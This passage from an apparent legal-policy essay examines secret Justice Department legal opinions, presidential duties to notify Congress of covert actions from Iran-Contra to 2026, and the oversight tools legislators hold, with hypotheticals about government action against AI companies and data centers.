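The opinion is still secret, so accounts of it come from unnamed people who have read it or heard about it. Two of them told The Intercept (2025) that OLC treated the drugs as lawful military targets because drug sales fund cartels with which the United States is supposedly at war. Latin Times, summarizing reporting by the New York Times, adds that OLC relied largely on Trump's claims about what the cartels intend. If so, Trump both wanted the strikes and supplied the factual basis for finding them legal. The opinion reportedly assures troops that they won't face prosecution, which a senior defense official called a "get out of jail free card".

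In October 2025 CNN reported that the Pentagon had sent lawmakers a legal justification that relied heavily on the OLC opinion, but that the agencies had not given them the opinion itself despite repeated requests. In November, Senator Richard Blumenthal and others asked the administration to release the opinion publicly with redactions, as the Justice Department had voluntarily done with opinions on strikes in Libya in 2011 and Syria in 2018. For covert action, section 3093 at least entitles the intelligence committees to ask for the legal basis, though an administration may offer a summary instead of the opinion.

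A lawsuit has made more progress. On September 30, 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer rejected two of the government's reasons for withholding the opinion: that it was legal advice to a client and that it was part of internal deliberation. The ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo* (2026) says the court found that the Defense Department had treated the opinion as its "effective law and policy" for the strikes. An agency can't easily claim that a document is only advice if it follows that document as a rule. ABC News' *US could be forced to release legal justification for boat strikes* (2026) reports that the judge left open whether the opinion is a protected presidential communication and ordered the government to show it to him privately. Ramirez's *U.S. Judge Demands Identification of Those with Access to Military Strike Justification* (2026)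 reports that in late October he gave the government 14 days to tell the court in confidence who had read the opinion, when and why.

This ruling could help in a later dispute over AI, because an agency that had based repeated orders on one OLC opinion would find it harder to keep that opinion private. But the ruling came more than a year after the first strike, and by then the campaign had killed 234 people, according to the ACLU. It also wouldn't help a company that didn't know the opinion existed.

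By contrast, OLC completed its opinion on the January 2026 capture of Maduro on December 23, 2025, eleven days before the raid. According to the Associated Press' *Trump administration lawyers blessed US operation to remove Maduro from power* (2026), OLC concluded that the raid would advance important US interests and fall short of "war in the constitutional sense". The Justice Department released a heavily redacted version of the opinion on January 13, ten days after the raid (Pompilio, *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela*, 2026).

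OLC took more care than Yoo had to disclose what it assumed and what it left out. KEYT reported that OLC tied its conclusion to the facts as officials had "briefed" them on December 22, and said it had not assessed whether the threat from Maduro was enough to justify an attack on Venezuela itself. But the lawyers finished the opinion only about a day after that briefing. Maurer (2026), in *This OLC Opinion Is ‘Bullshit’*, argues that lawyers motivated to "get to yes" tend to produce bad work, and that this opinion is an example.

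The Venezuela release showed that the government can separate legal reasoning from operational detail within two weeks, which weakens the case for keeping the boat opinion entirely secret. The government may have good reason to redact intelligence and tactics, since the boat strikes are continuing, but traffickers would gain little from learning why OLC thinks the president may kill them.

### An opinion on seizing a data center

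Suppose officials believe that an AI model running in an American data center is helping criminals attack hospitals, and they want federal agents to seize the building tonight without telling the public. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel would have to identify a law that allows it. None of the emergency, procurement and trade powers that presidents have used against AI companies clearly authorizes such a seizure, so the lawyers might have to rely on the president's own constitutional authority.

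That would lead them to *Youngstown*, the case Yoo left out. In April 1952 President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him within two months. In an influential concurring opinion, Justice Robert Jackson reasoned that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the act conflicts with what Congress wants.

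OLC would need to say which of these situations applies to the data center. Opponents of the seizure could argue that Congress has passed detailed laws on how presidents may direct companies in an emergency, and that seizing a building in a way those laws don't authorize defies what Congress chose. The government's best reply is probably that Congress might not be able to act in time. Truman had weeks to ask Congress for help with a strike everyone saw coming, whereas an attack on hospitals might kill people before a committee could meet. That argument is fairly strong for an overnight shutdown and much weaker for a seizure that lasts until spring, so the opinion should set a date after which its reasoning no longer applies.

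The lawyers would also have to check whether any law forbids the seizure. The servers probably hold email and files belonging to thousands of uninvolved customers, and agents who copied this data could violate surveillance law and the Fourth Amendment. If soldiers took part, they could violate the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits military involvement in law enforcement. The Fifth Amendment may require the government to pay for what it takes and to give the owner a chance to object. An order forbidding the company to talk about the seizure would raise a free speech problem.

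All of this depends on facts about the model that OLC's lawyers can't check themselves. They would need to know who had concluded that the model was assisting the attacks, how confident those people were, and whether shutting down one customer's account would work just as well. If the only source is the agency that wants the seizure, OLC should say so in its opinion. It should also list the facts that would change its answer, so that someone has to return to OLC if engineers discover the next morning that the attackers were using a different model.

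The company's staff would also want the opinion, because agents would probably need their passwords and help. An assurance that the Justice Department considers the seizure legal would largely protect them from federal prosecution, but it wouldn't stop customers from suing. The telephone companies that helped with Bush's surveillance program faced dozens of lawsuits, and Congress had to pass a law in 2008 to protect them.

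## Telling Congress: eight leaders, full committees, or later

Once lawyers have cleared a covert action, the president has to decide whether to inform both intelligence committees or only the Gang of Eight before it starts, or to inform nobody in Congress until later.

The president needs no justification to inform both committees in advance. To inform only the eight leaders, the president must find that extraordinary circumstances make this limit essential. The standard for informing nobody in advance is looser, because the U.S. Code requires the president to state reasons afterwards but doesn't say what reasons are good enough.

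A president who tells the eight leaders beforehand can keep the finding from the other committee members for years by renewing the restriction, but one who tells nobody beforehand must eventually "fully inform" both committees. A president who wants the fewest people to know over the life of an operation therefore does better to tell the eight leaders before it begins. This gives presidents a useful incentive to tell someone early, but only if the law eventually forces them to tell the committees.

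Lawyers have to infer that notice to the eight leaders must come before the operation, because the paragraph on limited notice doesn't say so. The next paragraph requires reasons for not giving "prior notice", which makes sense only if both other routes are forms of prior notice. The Office of Legal Counsel read an earlier version of the law the same way in 1986, so a president who told the eight leaders a month late and argued that nobody else needed to know would be contradicting the executive branch's own lawyers.

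### Ten months of silence about Iran

The phrase "in a timely fashion" comes from the 1974 law on covert action, which did not define it (Congressional Research Service, 2006). Serious dispute over its meaning began with President Reagan's secret arms sales to Iran.

In January 1985 Reagan signed a directive that required a written finding for every covert operation and acknowledged the duty to notify Congress. According to Prados and Jimenez-Bacardi, he reportedly signed the retroactive finding for the November 1985 arms shipment in haste. Officials drafted at least two more versions in January 1986, which left the operation with the National Security Council staff and gave the CIA a supporting role. Reagan approved the last on January 17. He and CIA Director Casey ordered officials not to tell Congress. No finding ever covered the diversion of arms-sale money to the Contras in Nicaragua.

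Congress heard nothing for about ten months, until the sales became public in November. At a press conference on November 19, Reagan said he had the right to put off reporting to Congress until he considered it proper. The White House had also withheld information from some of its own senior officials, contrary to the 1985 directive.

### The argument for waiting

Charles Cooper, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel, set out the legal defense in an opinion dated December 17, 1986. The Constitution gives the president "the executive Power," and Cooper took this to include nearly everything a government does in dealing with other countries, except what the Constitution assigns to someone else. He relied heavily on *United States v. Curtiss-Wright*, a 1936 case in which the Supreme Court called the president the "sole organ" of the federal government in international relations. He thought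 the core of this power included secret diplomacy, intelligence operations, and protecting Americans abroad, such as the hostages in Lebanon whom Reagan hoped to free.

Cooper then reasoned that a law infringing on this power would be unconstitutional, so lawyers should resolve any ambiguity in the president's favor. The word "timely" was ambiguous. Elsewhere in the same law, Congress had required agencies to keep the committees "fully and currently informed", and a Senate report had explained that this meant notice without delay, but the report gave no such explanation of "timely fashion". Cooper concluded that the president could wait until he judged that telling the committees would not interfere with the operation's success. That left the president "virtually unfettered discretion" over timing, unless his decision was "manifestly and indisputably unreasonable".

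Cooper was right that Congress had chosen a vague phrase. The drafters knew presidents claimed a constitutional right to keep some operations secret, and they deliberately left that dispute unresolved. Senator Huddleston, who managed the 1980 bill, wanted notice "as soon as possible", but told the Senate he expected the two branches to work matters out in practice.

But several steps in the argument are weak. A right to stay silent for a few dangerous days is valuable even if it doesn't last ten months. President Carter's silence before the hostage rescue mission protected the soldiers, and he lost little by having the committees briefed soon afterwards. Cooper was therefore wrong to write that the right to withhold *prior* notice would be "meaningless" if the president could not also stay silent until the whole undertaking was over.

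Huddleston had also said that a president might claim constitutional authority to withhold prior notice, but could not claim "the identical authority to withhold timely notice". This distinction hurts Cooper's case, but Cooper quoted the exchange and drew nearly the opposite lesson. He argued that if a president who withheld prior notice was already using a constitutional power, lawyers should read any further limit on that power narrowly.

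*Curtiss-Wright* helps a president less than its language suggests. Congress had authorized the arms embargo in that case, so the Court didn't have to decide what a president may do when Congress has ordered something else. Cooper acknowledged in a footnote that Justice Jackson had treated the Court's broad language as unnecessary to its decision, but disagreed with him.

Stansfield Turner's 1980 Senate testimony was another obstacle. Turner, who was Carter's CIA director, had said the executive should "generally" share long-running activities with Congress at the start. Cooper answered that "generally" does not mean "always", and that Turner had not considered projects that were both long and dangerous. He added that a stricter rule for long projects would push presidents toward quick military action and away from slow diplomacy. This is one of the better points in the opinion, since a fixed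 deadline for telling Congress does burden a year-long negotiation more than an overnight raid.

The opinion's account of the facts is also incomplete. It describes a diplomatic effort involving "limited quantities of defensive arms" but leaves out the retroactive finding and the diversion to the Contras, which the administration had admitted three weeks earlier. Cooper also did not explain why telling only the eight leaders would have endangered the hostages. He did say that he had written under "urgent time pressures" and had not tried to cover every argument on both sides.

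Under Cooper's test, a president who attacked a foreign AI lab might never have to notify Congress. If success includes hiding the US role, telling anyone could threaten that success for as long as the secret matters. Cooper also allowed the president to treat several related operations as a single undertaking. A president could therefore call every attack on a gang's rented servers part of one campaign and not notify Congress until the gang gave up.

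### The push for a 48-hour deadline

Cooper's view didn't prevail even among the officials who would have to follow it. Robert Gates, whom Reagan nominated to replace Casey, told senators that "timely" meant within several days, and hinted that he might resign if ordered to stay silent longer. Gates was not confirmed because of his links to Iran-Contra. William Webster, who got the job, defined "timely" the same way.

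In 1987 House Democrats introduced a bill that would have required notice within 48 hours. Reagan responded on August 7 with a letter promising not to delay notice by more than "two working days" after an operation began, except in "the most exceptional circumstances". Two working days can be much longer than 48 hours, since Congress might not hear until Tuesday evening about an operation that began on Friday evening. A later directive required the president to reconsider any delay beyond 48 hours at least every ten days, but everyone taking part in those reviews worked for him.

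Senator William Cohen, a Maine Republican and vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, called Reagan's exception a loophole. In September he introduced a bill to put the 48-hour limit into law. Cohen's deadline ran from the signing of the finding, while Reagan's ran from the start of the operation. Cohen's version would often have given Congress notice before an operation began, and the difference could be large if the operation needed weeks of preparation.

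The best argument against a fixed deadline is that some operations remain dangerous for more than two days. Carter's administration secretly helped six Americans escape from Iran. If a leak could have led to their capture, it was reasonable to wait until they were safe before telling Congress, because a late briefing would have done less lasting harm than their capture. An informant or a foreign government might also refuse to help unless the president promised complete silence. If the Constitution lets the president keep such a promise, Congress can't take that power away by statute.

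Cohen responded by asking how senators would "know that it's a proper exercise of his exclusive powers" if nobody told them about the operation. Under Cooper's rule, the president decides whether the reason for silence is good enough, and nobody outside the executive branch knows there is a decision to challenge. John McMahon, the former CIA deputy director who had discovered the missing Iran finding, supported the 48-hour limit in all circumstances. He told the Senate committee that it had to be a partner in intelligence, particularly since it controlled the funding. His testimony is especially persuasive because he had run secret operations and seen what happened when Congress didn't know about one.

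Webster agreed with Cohen that Iran-Contra would never have happened if Reagan had notified Congress. That may be too optimistic, since a few senior legislators learned of President Bush's surveillance program within weeks of its start in 2001, and it continued for years. But legislators briefed on the arms sales would very likely have asked where the money went.

Cohen has the better argument as long as the law lets a president limit notice to eight leaders. A risk to life is a good reason to keep a secret from a full committee, but a much weaker reason to keep it from all eight leaders, especially when dozens of officials and foreign contacts already know. The hardest case for Cohen's rule is an operation that depends on someone who has refused to let *any* legislator know.

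Other experienced officials disagreed with McMahon. Turner and another former CIA director, William Colby, opposed the House bill. Zbigniew Brzezinski and Henry Kissinger, both former national security advisers, joined a letter against a later version. In a draft statement for the Senate committee, Cooper argued that Congress was a legislature, not an administrative body, and didn't need detailed knowledge of almost every operation by a fixed date. He made a weaker case at the hearing. The Senate still passed Cohen's bill, 79 to 19, on March 15, 1988. The House held hearings on its own bill but never passed it.

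### From a promised deadline to the same old words

When George H. W. Bush became president in 1989, Cohen offered to accept the existing phrase if the administration agreed that it meant "within a few days" and withdrew Cooper's opinion. Otherwise he would try to bar the CIA from using its contingency reserve, which pays for unplanned operations, for covert actions that the president had not reported in advance.

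The law already required the CIA to notify committees before using the reserve. But in a footnote to his 1986 opinion, Cooper had concluded that a president who withheld notice of an operation could withhold notice of the spending too. He admitted that the provision was "clumsily drafted" and, read literally, might always require advance notice. Cohen's amendment would have removed that doubt. The Senate committee adopted it unanimously on July 14, 1989.

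William Barr, who had succeeded Cooper, argued that Congress couldn't use its control of money to make a president give up constitutional powers. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney recommended a veto. Other administration lawyers warned that if the statute plainly required notice within 48 hours and Bush ever waited longer, he and his advisers would face "a very real risk" of indictment for conspiring to violate it. The warning is good evidence that a fixed deadline would have changed how officials behaved, because a vague requirement of "timely" notice gave them little reason to fear indictment.

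In a letter of October 30, 1989, Bush told David Boren, the Senate committee's chairman, that he expected to give prior notice in almost every case and notice "within a few days" in the rare exceptions (White House, 1989). Any longer delay would rest on "my assertion of the authorities granted this office by the Constitution". The letter quoted Cooper's phrase about virtually unfettered discretion but did not endorse or withdraw it.

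The following year Congress passed an intelligence bill that would have rewritten the covert action rules. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Authorizing Appropriations for Fiscal Year 1991 for the Intelligence Activities* (1991), the administration had said Bush would sign it, but he vetoed it on November 30, 1990. Prados and Jimenez-Bacardi connect the veto to the fight over the contingency reserve, but the White House's memorandum (1990) gives a different main reason. Under the bill, a US request that a foreign government or private citizen carry out a covert action would itself have counted as a covert action, and Bush feared this would inhibit diplomats.

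Bush next objected to the explanation that House and Senate negotiators had attached to the bill. They wrote that a president could withhold prior notice only in "exigent circumstances", and that "in a timely fashion" meant "within a few days" without exception. Bush considered this a breach of the 1989 understanding. He was willing to promise notice within a few days, but not to accept a legal duty to give it.

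Congress removed the provision on requests, softened the explanation and kept the old phrase. When Bush (1991) signed the new bill on August 14, he said that it continued the existing duty "without substantive change" and repeated his 1989 promise. The congressional negotiators wrote that they could not rule out a president's constitutional claim to wait longer, but that the old phrase meant "within a few days".

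In 1991 Congress did leave any lawyer who wanted to revive Cooper's opinion with less statutory text to rely on. The 1980 law had imposed its reporting duties only to the extent consistent with the president's constitutional authority, and Cooper had cited this qualification to support his reading. The Senate Intelligence Committee dropped it because such qualifications could "invite evasion". But Cooper had argued mainly from the Constitution, and Congress couldn't remove that argument by amending a statute.

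### Covert actions that Congress heard about late

Since then, the public has learned of several failures or delays in telling Congress about secret matters. These cases fall under different laws, and most of the recent ones did not involve covert action.

| Date | Event | Legal category |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed May 2007 | Intelligence agencies failed to report a significant activity | Covert action, according to the House intelligence committee |
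| Disclosed June 2009 | The CIA had kept a counterterrorism program from Congress since 2001 | Covert action if carried out; officials disputed whether planning required notice |
| June 2025 | US forces struck Iranian nuclear sites without advance notice to the eight leaders | Open military operation |
| January 3, 2026 | US forces captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela without advance notice | Open military operation |
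| February 2, 2026 | A whistleblower complaint from May 2025 reached the eight leaders | Intelligence whistleblower law |
| February 27, 2026 | An official called seven of the eight leaders hours before strikes on Iran | Open military operation |

The 2007 case is the clearest breach. The House committee said that the agencies had violated the law by failing to tell Congress about a "significant covert action activity." The Federation of American Scientists' *Congress Not Told of Covert Action, Committee Complains* quotes the committee's report, which doesn't identify the activity. The agencies called the failure inadvertent. If so, no president had weighed the risks and chosen to delay, and arguments about the meaning of "timely" would not have helped. The committee proposed that the CIA's inspector general audit every covert action program at least once every three years. An audit might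 catch an unreported activity, though possibly years late.

On June 24, 2009, CIA Director Leon Panetta told both intelligence committees about a counterterrorism program that the agency had concealed from Congress for almost eight years. Panetta had learned of it the day before and canceled it. Press accounts described a plan to send small teams abroad to kill or capture al-Qaeda leaders. They also reported that Cheney, as vice president, had told the CIA not to inform Congress.

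Secretly killing people in other countries would be covert action. Those who defended not telling Congress argued that the program had never become fully operational, so there was nothing to report yet. Congress also knew that President George W. Bush's memorandum of September 2001 had authorized the CIA to kill terrorists. The dispute was therefore over whether years of planning and training under an existing authorization amounted to a significant undertaking. An administration building a tool to sabotage foreign AI labs could likewise argue that it had nothing to report until it used the tool.

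Officials have disagreed about whether well-known programs were covert actions. In 2009 Dennis Blair, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate committee that neither Bush's warrantless surveillance nor the CIA's detention and interrogation program was a covert action, so the administration should not have restricted notice to the eight leaders. The Congressional Research Service noted a discrepancy with public remarks by Michael Hayden, the former CIA director, about the interrogation program. Blair's view is surprising because the CIA had based that program on a covert action document. If two senior intelligence officials could not agree after the fact, a president deciding in a hurry could probably find a lawyer to support either classification.

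### Military operations and a whistleblower complaint

Section 3093 did not require the president to tell the eight leaders about the raid that captured Maduro or the strikes on Iran in June 2025 and February 2026, because these were acknowledged military operations. This reasoning does not apply to any earlier CIA operations in Venezuela under the president's finding.

According to the Washington Examiner's *Rubio alerted Gang of Eight before Iran attack* (2026), Secretary of State Marco Rubio defended not telling Congress before the Maduro raid by saying that notice could have jeopardized the mission and endangered service members' lives. He briefed the eight leaders on January 5, two days after the raid.

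Less than two months later, Rubio did give the leaders notice. He briefed them on Iran for an hour on Tuesday, February 24, and began calling them on Friday night, before the strikes. He reached seven of the eight, reportedly all but Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee. The Pentagon notified the armed services committees after the strikes began.

The February calls weaken the claim that telling a few legislators is too dangerous when American lives are at stake. The comparison is imperfect because a raid to seize one man depends more on surprise than an air campaign does, and fails if he moves to another house. But the calls show that an administration can contact nearly all the leaders in one evening. Officials who have an evening to prepare to disable a foreign data center usually have time to tell the Gang of Eight. They also need a plan for a leader who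 doesn't answer, since section 3093 lists all eight and makes no exception for a missed call.

The whistleblower complaint falls under a separate legal process for reporting wrongdoing in the intelligence agencies. The Office of Senator Warner (2026) published a letter in which Mark Warner and Himes objected that the complaint had taken about nine months to reach the eight leaders. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, blamed the delay partly on a lawyer who, she said, had not told her she needed to provide security guidance. The complaint was heavily redacted when the leaders saw it. They asked for the intelligence report behind it, but Gabbard's office refused to provide an unredacted copy, citing executive privilege. Warner and Himes called that refusal unprecedented.

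The letter shows how little the eight leaders may receive even after an official formally tells them something. It isn't evidence that the president violated section 3093, because nothing in it suggests that the complaint concerned a covert action.

Legislators also use ordinary intelligence reports to work out what to ask about, but they have not received them reliably. Banco and Landay (2026), in *Exclusive-US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, found that Gabbard's office briefly stopped sending reports to lawmakers and their staff after the June 2025 strikes on Iran, and again after Maduro's capture. Her team had accused lawmakers of leaking to the press. Both interruptions came when legislators had strong reason to ask what else the government was doing.

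*After Good Faith* (Curlee, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026. They will therefore chair both intelligence committees from January 2027, but if President Trump withholds prior notice of a finding, the law will still set no deadline for showing it to the new chairs.

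## What a notified legislator can do

A legislator who learns of a covert action can't veto it. In 1980 Senator Howard Baker got a provision into the Intelligence Oversight Act stating that the executive branch doesn't need the intelligence committees' approval before it starts an operation. Legislators can still object, withhold money or tell other people.

| What the legislator can do | Whose help it needs | Likely delay | Main drawback |
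|---|---|---|---|
| Object privately to the president | Nobody's | Hours | The president can ignore it |
| Hold up a nominee for a top CIA post | Other senators | Weeks, and only if a post is open | It has no direct effect on the operation |
| Refuse to refill the CIA's contingency reserve | A majority in either chamber | Up to a year | Other operations lose money too |
| Ban or restrict the operation by law | Both chambers and the president, or two-thirds of each chamber | Months | Colleagues have to know what they are voting on |
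| Tell the full intelligence committee | Nobody's | Days | The White House may stop trusting the legislator |
| Release the information under Senate rules | A committee majority, and the full Senate if the president objects | Weeks | It exposes the operation |
| Reveal it in a floor speech | Nobody's | The next time the chamber meets | It exposes the operation, and colleagues may punish the speaker |

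If an operation will be over by morning, a notified legislator's only practical choice is usually to object privately, because that is quick, needs no allies and keeps the operation secret.

### Objecting in private

In *The Agency and the Hill*, the CIA's history of its dealings with Congress, former CIA inspector general L. Britt Snider argues that private objections carry weight. He writes that if the committees still oppose an operation after discussing it, "most administrations will back off", because the president will want to have had Congress's support if the operation leaks or ends in disaster. Snider adds that such standoffs have been rare.

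The best-documented case is from 1988, when President Reagan signed three findings on Panama. The third let the CIA work with Panamanian officers to remove the country's ruler, Manuel Noriega, by force if necessary. It forbade the agency to assist in an assassination, but acknowledged that Noriega might die. The Senate intelligence committee had supported the first two findings, but voted 13 to 1 to have its chairman, David Boren, ask Reagan to withdraw the third. The administration thought the committee was overreacting, but promised to warn Noriega if it learned that the groups it was working with planned to kill him. It also spent more on the nonlethal aid that the second finding had authorized.

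Boren's committee later drew public criticism for its objection. In October 1989 a group of Panamanian officers tried and failed to overthrow Noriega, who had them executed. When members of Congress criticized President George H. W. Bush for not helping, his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, went on television and blamed the committee's opposition and its funding cuts. Boren replied that the committee had approved "all the money and authority" the administration wanted for Panama. Scowcroft's explanation of the failure was weak, because the officers had turned down the CIA's help. But it shows the political risk of objecting to a secret operation, since the public heard about the committee's objection only when an official wanted to blame someone.

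Other examples offer less evidence. Peter Hoekstra, a Michigan Republican who had chaired the House intelligence committee, said he once complained to President George W. Bush and got a policy changed, according to a newspaper report cited by the Congressional Research Service. The report doesn't identify the policy. In 2004 Nancy Pelosi, then the House minority leader, learned of a CIA plan to fund moderate parties in Iraq's elections and complained forcefully to Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser. The emptywheel blog post *Fred Hiatt Loves Torture* (2010) quotes *Time* magazine's account. Her complaint is good evidence that a congressional leader can reach the White House quickly, but not that the White House will change its plans.

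In July 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller sent Vice President Cheney a handwritten letter saying he could not endorse the warrantless surveillance program, but the program continued. He kept a sealed copy in the committee's offices.

### Cutting off the money

The CIA usually pays for a new covert action from its contingency reserve, a fund that Congress fills each year for operations nobody foresaw. The agency can spend this money without asking Congress again. Legislators can refuse funding only when the CIA needs more, which may be many months after the operation began.

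Refusing to refill the reserve takes only one chamber, because both have to approve new money, whereas a ban needs both chambers and the president's signature. But under limited notice, the eight leaders would have to explain the refusal to colleagues who don't know about the operation. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the leaders could probably persuade the committees to withhold the money, but only if they explained why.

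In 1976, Congress ended a covert action by cutting off its money for the first time. Senator Dick Clark, an Iowa Democrat who had been briefed on CIA support for two armed groups in Angola, traveled to Africa in August 1975 and discovered that South Africa's apartheid government was backing one of them. In December he proposed a ban on spending CIA money in Angola for anything except gathering intelligence, and President Ford signed it on February 9, 1976. Clark had learned the crucial fact on his own trip and press reports had already made the operation controversial, but the ban still took about two months to become law. Congress repealed it in 1985.

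Funding limits on the Contra war in Nicaragua had a more mixed record. In late 1983 Congress capped the program at $24 million for the year and barred the CIA from adding money from the reserve. According to the CIA history, the administration doubted it would get more money later, so it told the agency to step up attacks while the funding lasted. The mining of Nicaragua's harbors followed. Congress banned further support in October 1984, but National Security Council staff had already started raising money from foreign governments and private donors. The limits stopped the CIA's own funding, and without them the administration would have had little reason to seek outside money. But they also made the war more violent for a few months and shifted control of it to officials whom the intelligence committees did not oversee.

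Congress can also attach conditions to aid, which is a useful option between funding an operation and ending it. Just Security's *Will the Intelligence Committees Meet the Challenge of CIA Covert Action* describes a law passed under George H. W. Bush that tied aid for Angolan rebels to progress toward elections and cuts in Soviet arms. A senior US official later said the law had helped negotiations. The article may overstate the results, because its writer, a former congressional staff director, had worked on the bill.

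Presidents can sometimes bypass the intelligence committees by requesting money through other committees. In remarks quoted by emptywheel (2009), Pelosi complained that the Bush administration had put intelligence spending into supplemental bills, which provide money outside the regular budget. The appropriations committees could then approve the spending without the intelligence committees' usual review.

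Withholding money would be a particularly weak check on some actions against AI companies. The Contras needed weapons and pay every month, but the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic cost almost nothing to send, and refusing to refill the CIA's reserve would not have affected it. Congress could bar Commerce from spending money to enforce such an order, but that would require a new law, and the department lifted its controls after 18 days.

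### Telling the committee, the Senate or the public

Leaders have sometimes decided for themselves whether to share what they were told. Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee from 1978, recalled that he and his vice chairman, Barry Goldwater, kept a couple of matters to themselves and told the full committee about a couple of others. *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications* (Cumming, 2010) quotes his account. The account predates the Gang of Eight law, but that law's sponsors also expected the leaders to decide when to tell the committees.

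A senator on the intelligence committee who wants to go further can use Senate Resolution 400, which created the committee in 1976. Any committee member can demand a vote on releasing classified information, and the committee must hold it within five days. If the committee votes for release and the executive branch wants the information kept secret, the president has another five days to object personally and in writing. The committee can then send the dispute to the full Senate, which debates it in closed session. The process can take more than three weeks if everyone uses the time allowed. The senator must also tell the rest of the committee about an operation that the president may have disclosed to only eight members of Congress.

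The nearest precedent slightly predates the resolution. In November 1975 the Church Committee published its report on CIA assassination plots over President Ford's objection, after presenting it to a secret session of the Senate, which did not vote to stop publication. The plots were years old by then, so the report could inform the public but came too late to prevent them.

A faster option is a floor speech, in which a legislator can expose almost any operation in an afternoon. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say there, though their own chamber can still discipline them. A legislator who reveals only the part that seems illegal can't be sure the rest will stay secret. If the secret is a plan to isolate an AI agent that is still running, the agent might learn from the speech what to avoid.

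A less drastic option is to inform other members in secret. In 1983 Edward Boland, the Massachusetts Democrat who chaired the House intelligence committee, arranged a secret session to inform all House members about Nicaragua before they debated the program in public. Other members rarely defeat a covert action without such help. Snider found that nearly every amendment to restrict one had failed when the intelligence committee opposed it, because the committee controlled the information. Restrictions can fail even with the committee's support, as in 1986, when the House rejected a committee-backed ban on aid to Angolan rebels by 229 to 186.

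Nedal and Schramm (2025), in *Tip-toeing through the Tulips with Congress*, argue that public attention matters even when Congress passes nothing. They used floor speeches to measure congressional attention to intelligence and covert action during the Cold War, and found that presidents attempted fewer covert regime changes when attention was higher. Attempts began to fall before the oversight reforms of the mid-1970s and rose again in the 1980s, when most of the new rules were still in force, which suggests that formal rules weren't the main cause. But the result concerns large operations that often take months and involve many people, so it is much weaker evidence about a one-night cyberattack that no legislator has mentioned in public.

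### Briefings without notes or lawyers

Critics of limited notice say the briefings make most of these options useless. In January 2006 Representative Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, wrote to President Bush about the surveillance program, complaining that legislators in such briefings couldn't take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss what they heard with other committee members. Rockefeller had complained a few weeks earlier that the administration never gave the leaders a chance to approve or disapprove the program. Silvestre Reyes, who chaired the House committee from 2007, said "we were at a huge disadvantage" in restricted briefings, where he couldn't bring lawyers or subject experts.

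The restrictions on notes and lawyers matter because the leaders may hear a complicated legal theory only once, from officials who have spent weeks preparing it. A legislator without notes may not notice months later that the program has changed, and may not know which law the officials failed to mention if no lawyer can help. Section 3093 does not itself ban notes or lawyers, so a president could relax both restrictions without changing the law.

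Hoekstra replied that the leaders can take their concerns straight to the president. Other defenders point out that they can also use the budget to stop a program they oppose. The leaders formally have both powers, but a leader who can't discuss the program with colleagues can't easily persuade them to cut its funding.

Officials can also treat a legislator's silence as agreement. Two days after the Reagan administration decided in March 1986 to give Afghan rebels Stinger antiaircraft missiles, CIA Director Casey told only the two committees' leaders and staff directors. According to CIA records, neither committee held a follow-up hearing. Snider infers that the leaders agreed, which is reasonable because both committees had discussed the missiles for a year. Inferring agreement was much less reasonable in March 2004, when the White House reported that eight congressional leaders had agreed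 the surveillance program should continue and three of them later denied it.

Hoekstra made a similar argument in 2009, during a dispute over what Pelosi had known about CIA interrogations. He called it "nuts" for members to say there was nothing they could have done. He had a point, since even a restricted legislator can write a letter, as Rockefeller did. But a legislator's failure to object is weak evidence of approval if the briefing was incomplete, and an outsider usually can't tell whether it was.

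### Whether Congress leaks

The main argument for restricting briefings is that telling more people makes leaks more likely. In November 1975 the CIA's director testified about Angola to a closed Senate committee hearing, and *The New York Times* reported the testimony the next day. The House's Pike Committee report on the intelligence agencies leaked to a journalist soon afterwards. In 1995 House Speaker Newt Gingrich added $18 million to a secret part of the intelligence bill to change the behavior of Iran's government. The press reported this within weeks, and Iran's parliament set up a $20 million fund to counter the effort.

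The executive branch leaks too, and sometimes the president is the source. The Church Committee began looking into assassination plots after President Ford mentioned them to journalists off the record. Lawfare's *The Remarkably Open Syrian Covert Action* reports that both congressional and administration officials told the press how the committees had voted on the Obama administration's program to arm Syrian rebels. In October 2025 President Trump publicly confirmed the Venezuela finding.

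These examples show that a congressional leak is a real danger when a whole committee knows. None of the three congressional leaks above came from a briefing limited to the eight leaders. Bayh said that anyone who leaked the 1980 Iran rescue plan would have been "hung up by his thumbs". The examples can't show which branch leaks more often, because most leakers are never identified.

Reagan's fear of leaks was one reason he kept his Iran arms sales from Congress. The story came out anyway, in a Lebanese newspaper.

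### The 2009 proposal and the missing record

Under the House intelligence committee's failed 2009 bill, every member of both intelligence committees would normally have been briefed on a covert action, unless the committee, rather than the president, chose to limit the briefing. The committee accepted that the executive branch had to protect secrets, but said this had to be balanced against Congress's constitutional duty of oversight.

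In its veto threat, the Obama White House argued that the change would undermine "a long tradition spanning decades" of cooperation between the branches. Secrecy News, a newsletter on government secrecy, pointed out that the Gang of Eight procedure dated only from 1980 and that Congress had already refined it in 1991. The White House could have argued more persuasively that a president who doesn't trust the committees to restrict a briefing may give no prior notice at all.

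It is hard to say whether presidents have abused their power to restrict briefings, because nobody has published a count of limited notices. In 2013 the Congressional Research Service listed basic questions it couldn't answer from the public record: whether presidents had reserved limited notice for highly sensitive operations that put lives at risk, whether they had explained their reasons, whether they had later told the full committees about operations started without prior notice, and whether the eight leaders had ever decided to tell the committees themselves.

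The little available evidence tends to support the critics. In November 1985 the White House insisted on telling only the eight leaders about a finding for nonlethal aid to Angolan rebels. Four months later it told both full committees about a finding that allowed weapons. If sensitivity or risk to life had determined who was told, the weapons finding should have gone to the smaller group. Congress's investigation of the September 11 attacks also suggested that most notices about covert action against al-Qaeda had gone only to the eight. That may have been justified, since those operations often relied on secret sources and put lives at risk.

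### Friendly leaders and finished operations

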